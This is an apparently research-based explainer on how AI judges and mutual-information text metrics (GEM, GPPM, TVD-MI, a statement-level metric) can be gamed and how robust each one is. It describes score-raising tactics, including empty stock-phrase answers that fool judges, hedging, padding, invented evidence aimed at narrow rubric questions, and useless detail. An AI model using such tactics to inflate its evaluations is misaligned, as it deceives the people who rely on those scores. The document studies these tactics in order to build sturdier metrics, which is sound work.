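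Such a regression corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. This should correct for some changes in sentiment, though LMArena warns that positive sentiment may itself accompany better answers. The regression would still not correct for reorganising a text, or for hedging it without changing its sentiment.

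### Rewriting every text, or flagging its style

A developer could also have a model rewrite every candidate in one neutral style before the judge sees it. Two versions that differ only in polish should then read nearly the same, and the rewriter can drop empty sentences. Xu and colleagues prepare texts this way for GEM because its likelihoods are sensitive to writing style. The step doesn't guarantee robustness, since GEM still failed the rephrasing and hedging tests on conference reviews.

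There is little evidence on how well rewriting answers in a standard format works for AI judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tried it on 72 student maths solutions that an AI judge had marked at least two points too high or too low. After a model rewrote the solutions, 64 of the marks were still at least two points off and only two were exactly right, so poor presentation explained few of the errors. However, the study tested the judge's accuracy when nobody was trying to raise a score.

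Rewriting, almost by definition, still lets reviewers hedge or exaggerate. A faithful rewriter has to preserve the difference between "the method works" and "the method may have some merit", because that difference might be part of what the reviewer means.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, warn the judge about style instead of removing it. They took 600 research ideas from published papers and had a model write 15 variants of each. Some variants change only the presentation, for example by sounding more confident or stressing novelty. Others remove substance from the idea, add substance or introduce a flaw. They leave the judge itself unchanged and add a small trained module that identifies each text's style, estimates how far it departs from neutral and gives the judge an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate wording.

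Their style bias index is the average absolute difference in score between a stylised version and a plain paraphrase. The module reduced this index only from 0.566 to 0.501, but it helped the judge recognise substance far more. The judge scored the more substantial of two versions higher in 76 per cent of pairs, up from 50. It favoured a solid idea in plain language over a weak one in persuasive language 90 per cent of the time, up from 55.

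The index probably overstates the remaining bias because it uses absolute differences, so random errors raise it even when style has no effect on average. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.44 points in each score would produce an index of 0.5 by themselves. Scoring each text twice would show how much of the index is noise.

Hedging claims was the only manipulation that worked on every judge in every test by Xu and colleagues. None of the 15 variants uses it, so the module might not detect it.

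### Asking narrower questions

A judge asked for an overall score from 1 to 10 can easily reward style. A developer can instead ask it specific questions, such as whether a review names a weakness and gives evidence for it.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were steadier when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on the safety of an answer than when they marked school essays from 1 to 6. Their tests changed the wording, length and layout of a text without changing its content. The worst result for paraphrasing came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the expected mark to only 40 per cent of the essays. Each test used just ten essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

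The comparison is weaker evidence about narrow questions than it seems, because the two kinds of judgement concerned different texts and a yes-or-no verdict hides small shifts. If a paraphrase adds 0.3 points to a judge's impression of each essay, about three in ten essays will get a different mark after rounding to the nearest point, but a yes-or-no verdict will change only for those near the borderline. The bias remains, and may reappear when a developer adds up many such verdicts.

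Xu and colleagues provide better evidence by testing two metrics that both use Claude Haiku 4.5. The model failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests when it rated quality directly, and none when it only decided whether a candidate supported each claim in the reference. The second metric also subtracts credit for supporting claims from unrelated references, so the narrower question may explain only part of the difference.

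In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o was given four criteria and still rewarded padding, so naming the criteria is not enough. Narrow questions also give writers a target. A reviewer who knows the questions can write one confident sentence for each, inventing evidence if necessary, and a judge that has not read the paper may accept it.

### Training judges on empty answers

The most extreme manipulation is to submit an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges that receive a question, a correct reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct. They used ten kinds of empty candidate, containing either no words or only a stock phrase that could open any solution. On a set of questions from many subjects, GPT-4o accepted an average of 10 per cent of these answers and Llama 3 70B accepted 66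 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 each accepted fewer than 1 per cent.

Having the judge reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not work reliably and sometimes made the problem worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped considerably, which may mean that some judges were responding to the question and reference instead of checking the candidate.

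Zhao and colleagues then trained judges to reject such answers. They started with 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. These sentences usually describe what the solution will do without doing any of it. The researchers made sure that none of these sentences matched the empty answers in the test. They then trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

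On the questions from many subjects, the smaller model accepted none of the empty answers and the larger one at most 0.2 per cent. Much of this resistance came from ordinary training. An earlier model of the smaller size, trained only on the original 160,000 examples, already accepted almost none of them. The extra examples made a clearer difference on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. The earlier model accepted several kinds of empty answer about 11 per cent of the time, while the new smaller model accepted no kind more than 3 per cent of the time. The larger model's rates reached about 5 per cent.

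The smaller model's verdicts closely matched human ones, so the judges had not simply learned to reject answers. On 500 answers graded by hand, its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1. The smaller model's agreement with GPT-4o was as high as the earlier model's.

This repair covers one narrow family of manipulations. Zhao and colleagues leave open how it handles phrases that usually come near the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the result. The manipulations that worked best on the 2026 judges all start from a real answer and keep most of its content, so a judge that has learned to reject empty answers may still give a higher score to a rephrased or hedged review.

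## Why mutual information resists gaming, and where the guarantee stops

Each fix to an AI judge blocks particular tricks, such as padding or empty answers, and a writer can then look for another. Mutual information offers a broader defence because, by a theorem of information theory, rewriting a text cannot increase its mutual information with a reference if the rewriter uses only the text. However, the theorem applies to the true mutual information, which nobody can compute for real texts, and it does not cover several ways of gaming a score.

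### Two measures of shared information

Suppose papers are good or bad with equal odds. The candidate's one-word verdict on each paper is right 90 per cent of the time, the reference's verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Mutual information compares the actual probability of each pair of verdicts, p(x, y), with the probability the pair would have if the verdicts were independent, p(x)p(y). Here p(x)p(y) is always 0.25.

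| | Reference: good | Reference: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: good | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Candidate: bad | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Total-variation mutual information is half the sum of the absolute differences:

I_TV = ½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|.

All four differences are 0.12, so it equals 0.24. It is 0 for unrelated texts and never exceeds 1.

Shannon mutual information, the older and better-known measure, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

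I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

This comes to 0.74 × log₂(1.48) + 0.26 × log₂(0.52) = 0.173 bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

Both measures belong to a family called f-mutual information. If r is the ratio p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)), every member has the form Σ p(x)p(y) f(r), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Shannon information uses f(r) = r log r, and total-variation information uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the ½, so their total-variation figures are twice as large.)

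Now suppose the candidate's author gets lazy:

| Candidate's verdicts | Agreement with reference | Total-variation | Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 74% | 0.24 | 0.173 |
| Half replaced by coin flips | 62% | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Guessing on half the papers halves the total-variation information but cuts the Shannon information by about three quarters.

The reference does not have to be reliable. In this example, if the candidate is right with probability a and the reference with probability b, the total-variation information is ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1). With a reference that is right 60 per cent of the time, a candidate that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.08, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.04. Both scores are lower than they would be with a better reference, but the candidates are still ranked correctly.

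The guarantee holds only on average. Shannon mutual information averages a score for each paper. Here that score is +0.57 when the candidate's and reference's verdicts agree and −0.94 when they disagree. The verdicts disagree on 26 out of 100 papers, and on 18 of those the candidate loses points even though it is right and the reference is wrong.

### The data-processing inequality

Let X be the candidate, Y the reference and X′ a rewritten version of the candidate. The data-processing inequality states that if the rewriter has no access to Y except through X, then

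I_f(X′; Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y).

The rewriter may act at random, and the inequality holds for every measure in the family.

The surplus of a pair is the difference p(x, y) − p(x)p(y). A rewriter who cannot see the reference can only move each candidate text's surpluses to other texts. When two texts become the same text, their surpluses add up, and a positive and a negative surplus partly cancel. The sum of absolute surpluses, and with it total-variation information, can therefore fall but never rise. In the example, replacing half the verdicts with coin flips leaves three quarters of the verdicts as they were and changes a quarter. The surplus for two "good" verdicts becomes 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06, which is half its old value.

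The guarantee covers padding with fixed filler, which leaves the information unchanged because different texts remain different. It also covers rephrasing by a language model, hedging, and exaggeration, as long as these edits use only the candidate text. None of these can raise the true information, so the developer does not have to anticipate each one.

### Paying people for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme of paying people for mutual information relies on the same inequality, because anything a participant does to her honest opinion before reporting it is data processing. No strategy earns her more than honesty, whatever the others do, and if she switches from honesty to another strategy, no one else's expected payment rises either.

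They also consider participants who can skip the work and report something uninformative. Suppose a reviewer's reward is the total-variation information between her verdicts and a random peer's, and the effort of reading a paper is equivalent to losing 0.06 of that reward. If she reads, she earns 0.24 from a peer who also read and nothing from one who didn't, so she should read only if more than a quarter of her peers do. For a text metric, this means careless references reduce the reward for a careful candidate.

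Weighing payment against effort, either doing all the work or doing none is always at least as good as doing half. Guessing on half the papers saves half the effort, but it loses half the payment under total-variation information and three quarters under Shannon information.

Kong and Schoenebeck warn that an organiser could not yet run this scheme. Mutual information depends on the probabilities of all possible pairs of reports, but the organiser sees only the reports submitted. She has to estimate the mutual information from them, and the same problem arises with text metrics.

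### What happens when the score is only an estimate

Suppose that a metric's average score differs from the true information by at most ε, both for the original texts and for every manipulated version of them. Xu and colleagues (2026) show in three steps that a manipulation M then raises the average score by at most 2ε:

1. The average score of the manipulated texts is at most their true information plus ε.
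2. By the data-processing inequality, their true information is at most that of the originals.
3. The true information in the originals is at most their average score plus ε.

In symbols,

E[S(M(X), Y)] ≤ I(M(X); Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ E[S(X, Y)] + 2ε.

If the true information is 0.24 and ε is 0.05, the metric could give the originals 0.19 and the padded versions 0.29. Padding would gain 0.10, the most the bound allows. By the same reasoning, the score must fall if an alteration destroys more than 2ε of information. Replacing half the verdicts with coin flips destroys 0.12, so the score must fall by at least 0.02, but with an ε of 0.07 it might not fall.

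Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong, because the estimate must be accurate for manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones. In practice the estimate comes from a language model trained on ordinary writing. It may be far off for texts unlike those people normally write, and a writer who wants a higher score has a reason to look for such texts. Robertson and Koyejo significantly raised an estimate based on word probabilities just by appending the same string of X's to summaries, although a constant string carries no information.

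Some metrics have a better guarantee. Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that GEM's gain is at most ε rather than 2ε, where ε measures only how badly the language model predicts references from the original texts. GEM's score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference. This is a proper scoring rule, so wrong predictions lower the average score, and a strange text that worsens the model's predictions is more likely to lower the score than raise it. Robertson and Koyejo's metric has a similar protection because its expected score never exceeds the true total-variation information. If a language model instead directly estimates how strongly one text supports another, there is no such protection, and its estimate may be too high for a strange text.

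Even with this protection, a rewrite can score higher by making existing information easier to find. Xu and colleagues (2026) suspect this happened with GEM and the rephrased conference reviews. For example, if two reviews share 0.24 of information but the candidate is so badly organised that the metric measures only 0.15, a tidier version might score 0.22 without containing anything new.

### Reversing every verdict

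If the candidate's author reverses every verdict, the candidate agrees with the reference on only 26 per cent of papers. This swaps the rows of the probability table but leaves the total-variation information at 0.24 and the Shannon information at 0.173 bits, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. The reversal lowers neither measure only because it is consistent. Reversing a randomly chosen quarter of the verdicts lowers the total-variation information to 0.12, and reversing a random half lowers it to 0.

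Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment rule can always make honest reviews earn more than reversed ones if the organiser knows nothing in advance about how opinions are distributed. Two conferences could be mirror images, with reviewers at one having good impressions wherever reviewers at the other have bad ones. Honest reviews at the first conference would look exactly like reversed reviews at the second, so the organiser would have to pay both the same. If honesty earned more than reversal at the first conference, reversal would therefore earn more at the second. Kong and Schoenebeck consider this a mild limitation, because reversing every answer is unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth.

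A metric can do better because it is built with information about what words normally mean. The papers do not work through this case, but a simple score illustrates it. The score adds ½ if the candidate's verdict matches the reference's and subtracts ½ if it does not. It then subtracts the same quantity calculated with a reference about an unrelated paper. Verdicts on unrelated papers match half the time, so this second part averages zero.

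| Candidate | Reference | Agreement | Total-variation information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 74% | 0.24 | +0.24 |
| Reversed | Honest | 26% | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 74% | 0.24 | +0.24 |

An honest candidate's score equals the information it provides, but a candidate that reverses its judgments loses 0.48. With the logarithmic version, the score falls from +0.173 to −0.551. Both scores take "good" to mean good, whereas the true information would be recalculated using the reversed meanings.

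The last row of the table shows the remaining weakness, which is that the liar's score recovers completely if the references are reversed too. Kong and Schoenebeck found the same weakness in a version of peer prediction that rewards a report for how much it improves the prediction of a peer's report. Honesty is best when the others are honest, but the organiser cannot tell if everyone has switched to another code.

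The protection also depends on the question used in the metric. A reversed review is still about the same paper, so a language model asked only whether two reviews concern the same paper should answer yes before and after the reversal.

### When the rewriter consults the task

The data-processing inequality no longer applies if the rewriter looks at anything besides the candidate that is related to the reference. Suppose an editor's assistant reads each paper and corrects the candidate review's mistakes, so that the review's verdicts are always right. The total-variation information rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and the increase is deserved because the review now contains more information. But once the rewriter has the paper, we can't use the theorem to tell a deserved increase from an undeserved one.

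A language model that rephrases a review can add outside information even without access to the paper. The conference ICLR publishes its reviews, so the reference may be in the model's training data. If the model's output draws even a little on the reference, the theorem's condition fails. As with other data contamination, the remedy is to use recent papers.

The inequality also assumes that the two writers do not coordinate. If two reviewers agree to open with "Overall" for odd-numbered submissions and "In summary" for even-numbered ones, their opening words share one bit of Shannon information and 0.50 of total-variation information. The 0.50 is about twice the total-variation score of an honest verdict.

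### Useless detail

A writer can get a similar benefit without coordinating. Suppose half the papers are about images and half about speech, and the reference always names the topic correctly as well as giving its verdict. An editor who has the abstract learns nothing from a review that names the topic, but the candidate can gain a lot by doing so:

| The candidate gives | Total-variation | Shannon (bits) | Total-variation, given the topic |
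|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict only | 0.24 | 0.173 | 0.24 |
| The topic only | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The topic and the verdict | 0.50 | 1.173 | 0.24 |

By both measures, naming the topic raises the score more than judging the paper does. Total-variation information has a further problem. Once the candidate has named the topic, the score is the same with or without a verdict, even though the verdict is all the editor needs. The measure depends only on which pairs of reports are more common than chance and by how much in total. Two reports with the same topic and opposite verdicts are still slightly more common than chance (0.065 against 0.0625), so they are counted together with pairs whose verdicts agree.

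Shannon information avoids this second problem because its function f curves everywhere. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that for such functions, merging two reports lowers the information whenever their ratios r differ. The function ½|r − 1| is straight on each side of r = 1, so merging two reports whose ratios are on the same side doesn't change the information.

The last column of the table shows a remedy for both measures. Conditional mutual information is calculated separately for each value of something the reader already knows, Z, and then averaged:

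I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(Z = z) I(X; Y | Z = z).

When papers share a topic, naming the topic adds no information. Xu and colleagues (2024) use this formula, with the paper's abstract as Z, for the version of GEM that gives no credit for information already in the abstract.

Conditioning on the abstract does not remove useless details that come from the rest of the paper, so a writer could raise her score by packing them in. The inequality does not prevent this because the details come from the source rather than from her own report, and Robertson and Koyejo exclude this strategy from their guarantee. They note that total-variation information cannot exceed 1, which limits how far the score can rise, but such a writer could still outscore better ones. They suggest task-specific rules, a metric based on richer questions, or separate quality checks. They did not test writers who use this strategy.

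A detail raises a review's score only if it helps to predict the reference. Listing dataset sizes, for instance, adds nothing if the sizes are unrelated to what other reviewers wrote. The same rule can hurt a good reviewer. If only she notices that a proof is wrong, and nothing in the other reviews is related to that mistake, her discovery doesn't raise her score. Robertson and Koyejo therefore describe their score as a measure of information shared with peers, not of correctness.

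### References written by one model

Xu and colleagues (2024) concede that their method needs references with some original human content. They write that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose a model's verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time, and a second run of the same model repeats the first run's verdict on 95 per cent of papers, including most of those it got wrong. If the first run serves as the reference, the second scores 0.45 in total-variation information. An independent reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.24. A reviewer who is never wrong scores only 0.30, less than the second run, because that reviewer doesn't repeat the first run's mistakes.

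This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the two runs do share information, though much of it is about how this model reacts to papers. Human reviewers who trained together may share habits too. Mixing references from different people and models should reduce the advantage, because a candidate would then have to match several sets of habits.

### How much a finite sample can certify

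A developer may want a procedure that uses N pairs of texts to calculate a minimum for the information the two sets share, and that is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the texts are like. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that when N is at least 50, the minimum calculated by any such procedure will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 1,000 pairs, the limit is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits.

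They argue that Shannon information is hard to certify from a sample. Suppose a procedure measures it by comparing matched pairs of texts with unmatched ones, and one unmatched pair in N looks just like a matched pair. No kind of pair can then be more than N times as common among matched pairs as among unmatched ones, so the information cannot exceed ln N nats. But a sample of N unmatched pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of these lookalikes, so a procedure that must almost always be right cannot certify more than ln N nats, or about 10 bits when N = 1,000. Total-variation information hardly changes in the same situation, because one lookalike in 1,000 lowers it by only a thousandth of its value.

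Robertson and Koyejo extend the work of McAllester and Stratos to the whole family of measures. Their Theorem 3.3 covers procedures that see only how often each pair of texts recurs in the sample and cannot read the texts. Let the procedure be wrong with probability at most δ, choose any whole number k, and let m = 2kN². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the certificate is no higher than

f(m)/m + (1 − 1/m) f(0).

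For N = 1,000 and k = 20, m is 40 million. If δ is 5 per cent, the statement holds at least 90 per cent of the time. For total-variation information the ceiling is 1 − 1/m, or 0.999999975, almost the highest possible value. For Shannon information it is log₂ m, or 25.3 bits. Doubling the sample raises the Shannon ceiling by only 2 bits.

The proof constructs a second distribution that the procedure cannot tell from the first:

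1. Keep the kN² most common pairs of texts as they are.
2. Spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² pairs, and drop all the others.
3. The new distribution has at most m possible pairs, so its information cannot exceed the ceiling.
4. In both distributions, each of the rarer pairs has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). The chance that any of them appears twice in a sample of N is at most 1/(2k), or 2.5 per cent here.
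5. If none appears twice, the two distributions produce samples with the same pattern of repeats. The procedure must return the same number for both, and that number has to be safe for the distribution with less information.

(The lemma that Robertson and Koyejo use for step 3 covers only distributions in which each candidate text goes with exactly one reference text. The two ceilings given here also hold without that restriction.)

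The theorem sets an upper limit on any certificate but doesn't guarantee that one can reach it. For long texts, a procedure that only counts repeats would certify nothing under either measure. Robertson and Koyejo do not make this point, but it follows from their definition. Nearly every review is unique, so a sample of 1,000 pairs contains 1,000 different candidates and 1,000 different references. Unrelated reviews would produce the same pattern, so the only certificate the procedure could safely give is zero.

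A useful certificate has to come from reading the texts. Suppose a language model, with its instructions fixed in advance, labels 90 per cent of matched pairs and 20 per cent of unmatched pairs as reviews of the same paper. The difference of 0.70 is a lower bound on the total-variation information. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, allowing for sampling error reduces the bound to about 0.67 at 95 per cent confidence. The developer does not have to assume that the model is accurate, because a worse model would only weaken the bound. This is the best practical argument for total-variation information, although a high certificate may reflect only shared topics.

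Shannon information can still be useful without a certificate. McAllester and Stratos estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. By the formula above, certifying that much by counting repeats would take at least 180 million billion pairs. They instead measured how unpredictable an article is to a model, then subtracted how unpredictable it is once the model has read the related article. This estimate can be too high or too low. For shuffled pairs it was −2.4 bits, although true mutual information is never negative. But to find out whether padding raises a score, a developer only needs to test the difference between two estimates, which doesn't require certifying either total.

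## Building a metric from mutual information

Nobody can compute the true mutual information between two reviews, so a developer has to choose how to estimate it. Existing metrics look very different. One uses probabilities from a small language model, while another needs only a model's yes-or-no answers. Xu and colleagues (2026) show that all of them result from four choices: the measure of information, the estimator, the unit of text and the source of predictions.

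### The four choices

The measure is either Shannon or total-variation information. Both depend on r, the ratio of how often a pair of texts occurs to how often it would occur if the texts were unrelated. The developer needs the size of r for Shannon information, because a matched pair scores log r, but for total-variation information it can be enough to know whether r is above or below 1.

A direct estimator puts an estimate of r into the formula for the measure. A variational estimator uses a critic, a function that should give higher numbers to pairs of texts from the same task than to pairs from different tasks. The developer applies the critic to the candidate and its reference, then to the candidate and a negative reference, which comes from a different task. For total-variation information, the ideal critic T returns ½ when r is above 1 and −½ when r is below 1, and the score is

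S = T(x, y) − T(x, y⁻),

where y⁻ is the negative reference. A language model's answer to a yes-or-no question can serve as this critic.

The unit of text can be a token, a single statement or the whole text. Splitting a text into statements can lose information but cannot add any, by the data-processing inequality. But language models tend to judge single facts more reliably than long passages, so splitting may still improve the estimate.

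Predictions come either from the probabilities a language model gives to each token or from its answers to questions. Token probabilities are available for open models, but some commercial services do not reveal them. Asking questions works with any model. The model can answer yes or no, or rate on a seven-point scale how strongly one text supports another. Xu and colleagues convert these ratings into values of r from 1/8 to 8.

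A developer often has little say over the unit of text and the source of predictions. Without token probabilities she has to ask questions, and if she cannot split texts reliably she has to use whole ones. She can still choose the measure and the estimator. Token probabilities only work with tokens, while questions work with statements or whole texts, so there are three ways to pair a source with a unit. With two measures and two estimators, that makes 12 possible designs, three of which earlier papers had covered.

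### GPPM, GEM and GEM-S

Lu and colleagues (2024) designed the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) to pay reviewers. It rewards a review (the candidate, x) for helping a language model predict another review of the same item (the reference, y). In the token version, the model computes the probability of y one token at a time, given x, and the score is log p(y | x). In the judgment version, a model estimates how likely each statement in y is, given x.

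They tested it by replacing human conference reviews with reviews by GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. The average score fell with both models, and fell further with GPT-3.5. Another version, GSPPM, gives a review credit only for what it predicts beyond a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract. It penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, turns this payment rule into a metric. Xu and colleagues (2024) subtract the log probability that the model gives to the reference before it has seen the candidate:

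GEM = log p(y | x) − log p(y).

Subtracting log p(y) makes scores comparable between candidates with different references. Suppose one candidate raises the log probability of a short reference from −200 to −180, and another raises that of a long reference from −500 to −470. GPPM gives them −180 and −470, so the first scores higher only because its reference is short. GEM gives them 20 and 30. A payment scheme does not need the subtraction, because a reviewer's review cannot change log p(y), so subtracting it makes no difference to what she decides to write.

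If two reviewers favour the same phrases, their reviews will predict each other's wording well even if the reviewers disagree. To reduce this effect, GEM uses a language model to rephrase and summarise both texts in a standard style before scoring them. On the student reviews in the 2024 study, this step increased the Spearman correlation with an instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43.

GEM-S also gives the scoring model a synopsis z:

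GEM-S = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | z).

To see the effect, suppose that both reviews name a paper's topic, hospital readmissions, and complain that all the patients come from one ward. These probabilities are invented:

| Part of the reference | Before reading the candidate | After | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 | 4.6 |
| Topic, given the abstract | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 0 |
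| Complaint about the ward | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 3.0 |
| Complaint about the ward, given the abstract | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 3.0 |

GEM gives the candidate 7.6, mostly for naming the topic. GEM-S gives it 3.0, all for the complaint.

The difference also appears in real reviews. When Xu and colleagues replaced conference reviews with ones a model wrote from the abstract alone, GEM fell by 0.19 standard deviations and GEM-S by 0.57. GEM-S also agreed slightly better than GEM with the instructor's grades. Its correlation with them was 0.48, below the 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge.

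### TVD-MI and the statement-level metric

Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI uses a variational estimator to measure the total-variation information between whole texts. They prompt a model to judge whether two texts share a source by looking for shared details, similar topics and overlap that would be unlikely if the sources were different. They don't instruct it to consider whether the texts agree.

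The statement-level metric is the claim-by-claim metric that Xu and colleagues (2026) propose. It keeps TVD-MI's measure and estimator but splits each reference into statements. For each statement, a model decides whether the candidate supports it. The score is the share of the matched reference's statements that the candidate supports, minus the same share for the negative references. (In the paper's formula the critic returns ½ or −½ for each statement, but the halves cancel.)

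Take the earlier invented review, which recommends rejecting a paper on hospital readmissions because all its patients came from one ward. Here it is scored against another review of the same paper and a review of a paper about bridges:

| Matched reference | Supported? | Negative reference | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts readmissions from discharge notes | Yes | The paper proposes a cheaper crack sensor | No |
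| It is faster than earlier models | Yes | The field trial covered only one bridge | No |
| The test and training patients share a ward | Yes | The sensor's battery life is unclear | No |
| The paper is well written | No | The paper is well written | No |
| There is no comparison with a simple baseline | No | The paper should be rejected | Yes |

The candidate supports three of the five matched statements and one of the five negative ones, so it scores 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.4. Now suppose the reviewer adds one sentence:

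| Added sentence | Matched | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.4 |
| "The paper is well written." | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0.4 |
| "The paper lacks a comparison with a simple baseline." | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| "The authors had no ethical approval." (invented) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.4 |

The specific point about the baseline raises the score, but generic praise has no effect on it here because the bridge review contains praise too. With other references, praise might raise or lower the score slightly, but these differences cancel out on average if praise is equally common in matched and negative references.

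The false accusation does not lower the score, because the formula divides by the number of statements in the reference and so measures only how much of the reference the candidate covers. A developer could also check what share of the candidate's statements the reference supports, but this would penalise a reviewer for finding a real flaw that everyone else missed. Somebody has to check the candidate's claims against the paper to tell the false accusation from the real discovery.

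The choice of negative references determines which content counts as generic. Xu and colleagues took them from the same class for one set of student reviews, from the same topic for long answers, and from the whole conference for conference reviews. A conference reviewer could therefore probably earn some credit just by naming the paper's field. Negative references from papers in the same field would remove most of that credit.

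Like TVD-MI, the statement-level metric has an expected score that cannot exceed the true total-variation information.

### Agreement with human ratings

Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the Spearman correlation between human ratings and the scores from all 12 designs. The token designs used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the others used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Unit of text | Measure and estimator | Peer Grading-WH | Peer Grading-XLSK | SummEval | MedAESQA |
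|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Shannon, direct (GEM) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Token | Shannon, variational | −0.22 | −0.36 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Token | Total-variation, direct | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Token | Total-variation, variational | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Whole text | Shannon, direct | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Whole text | Shannon, variational | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
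| Whole text | Total-variation, direct | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Whole text | Total-variation, variational (TVD-MI) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Statement | Shannon, direct (GPPM, judgment version) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Statement | Shannon, variational | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Statement | Total-variation, direct | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Statement | Total-variation, variational (new) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

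Among the mutual-information metrics, GEM did best on student reviews, though the statement-level metric nearly matched it on Peer Grading-XLSK. The statement-level metric, whose correlations range from 0.20 to 0.47, did best on summaries and medical answers. The best AI judge did better than both metrics on every dataset.

Some designs did worse than random scores would. Xu and colleagues do not explain why, but the formulas may be the reason. One formula for direct total-variation scores is ½|1 − 1/r|. When the model rates the candidate as strongly supporting the reference, r is 8 and the score is 0.44. When it gives the lowest level of support, r is 1/8 and the score is 3.5. With exact ratios, the average score would still equal the total-variation information, but individual texts are ranked in the wrong order. The paper's alternative formula, ½|r − 1| with a negative reference, gives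 3.5 to a candidate that seems to strongly support a review of an unrelated paper.

The variational estimator for Shannon information subtracts r itself for the negative reference. Token probabilities can produce very large values of r, so one bad estimate may outweigh all the others. If the model wrongly puts log r at 7, the candidate loses about 1,100 points. On the seven-point scale, r never exceeds 8, and the same estimator did reasonably well on the student reviews. A developer therefore has to check that a formula ranks individual texts sensibly as well as giving the right average.

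### Resistance to gaming

To limit the cost, Xu and colleagues ran the gaming tests on only one design for each unit of text.

| Metric | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that failed to lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level | 0 | 3 |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge with the fewest failures, failed 18 and 4. The paper says its designs were chosen for having the best correlations, but this is doubtful for TVD-MI. Among the designs that use whole texts, the variational estimator for Shannon information had a higher average correlation than TVD-MI, 0.22 against 0.14. Nobody yet knows how that estimator would do on the gaming tests.

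TVD-MI's perfect record on manipulations is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because noise in the scores can hide an increase. TVD-MI also rose significantly after some degradations. Compressing medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised it by 0.34 ± 0.17 standard deviations, and compressing news summaries raised it by 0.19 ± 0.15. A writer could therefore raise the score by leaving out information, but the study counts this as a failed degradation test, not a successful manipulation.

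TVD-MI's question detects the wrong topic much better than the wrong opinion. Replacing conference reviews with reviews of other papers lowered the score by 8.98 standard deviations, but reversing their verdicts changed it by only −0.05 ± 0.14. The reversal significantly lowered the statement-level metric's scores on all three sets of peer reviews. On Peer Grading-WH, they fell by 0.84, compared with 0.39 for GEM and 0.21 for TVD-MI.

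The statement-level metric's lack of successful manipulations is more convincing because its scores are steadier. Hedging, which raised every judge's scores on every dataset, had these effects:

| Dataset | Change in the statement-level score after hedging |
|---|---|
| Peer Grading-WH | −0.04 ± 0.08 |
| Peer Grading-XLSK | −0.13 ± 0.10 |
| ICLR 2026 | −0.19 ± 0.08 |
| LFQA-E | 0.00 ± 0.09 |
| MedAESQA | −0.08 ± 0.07 |

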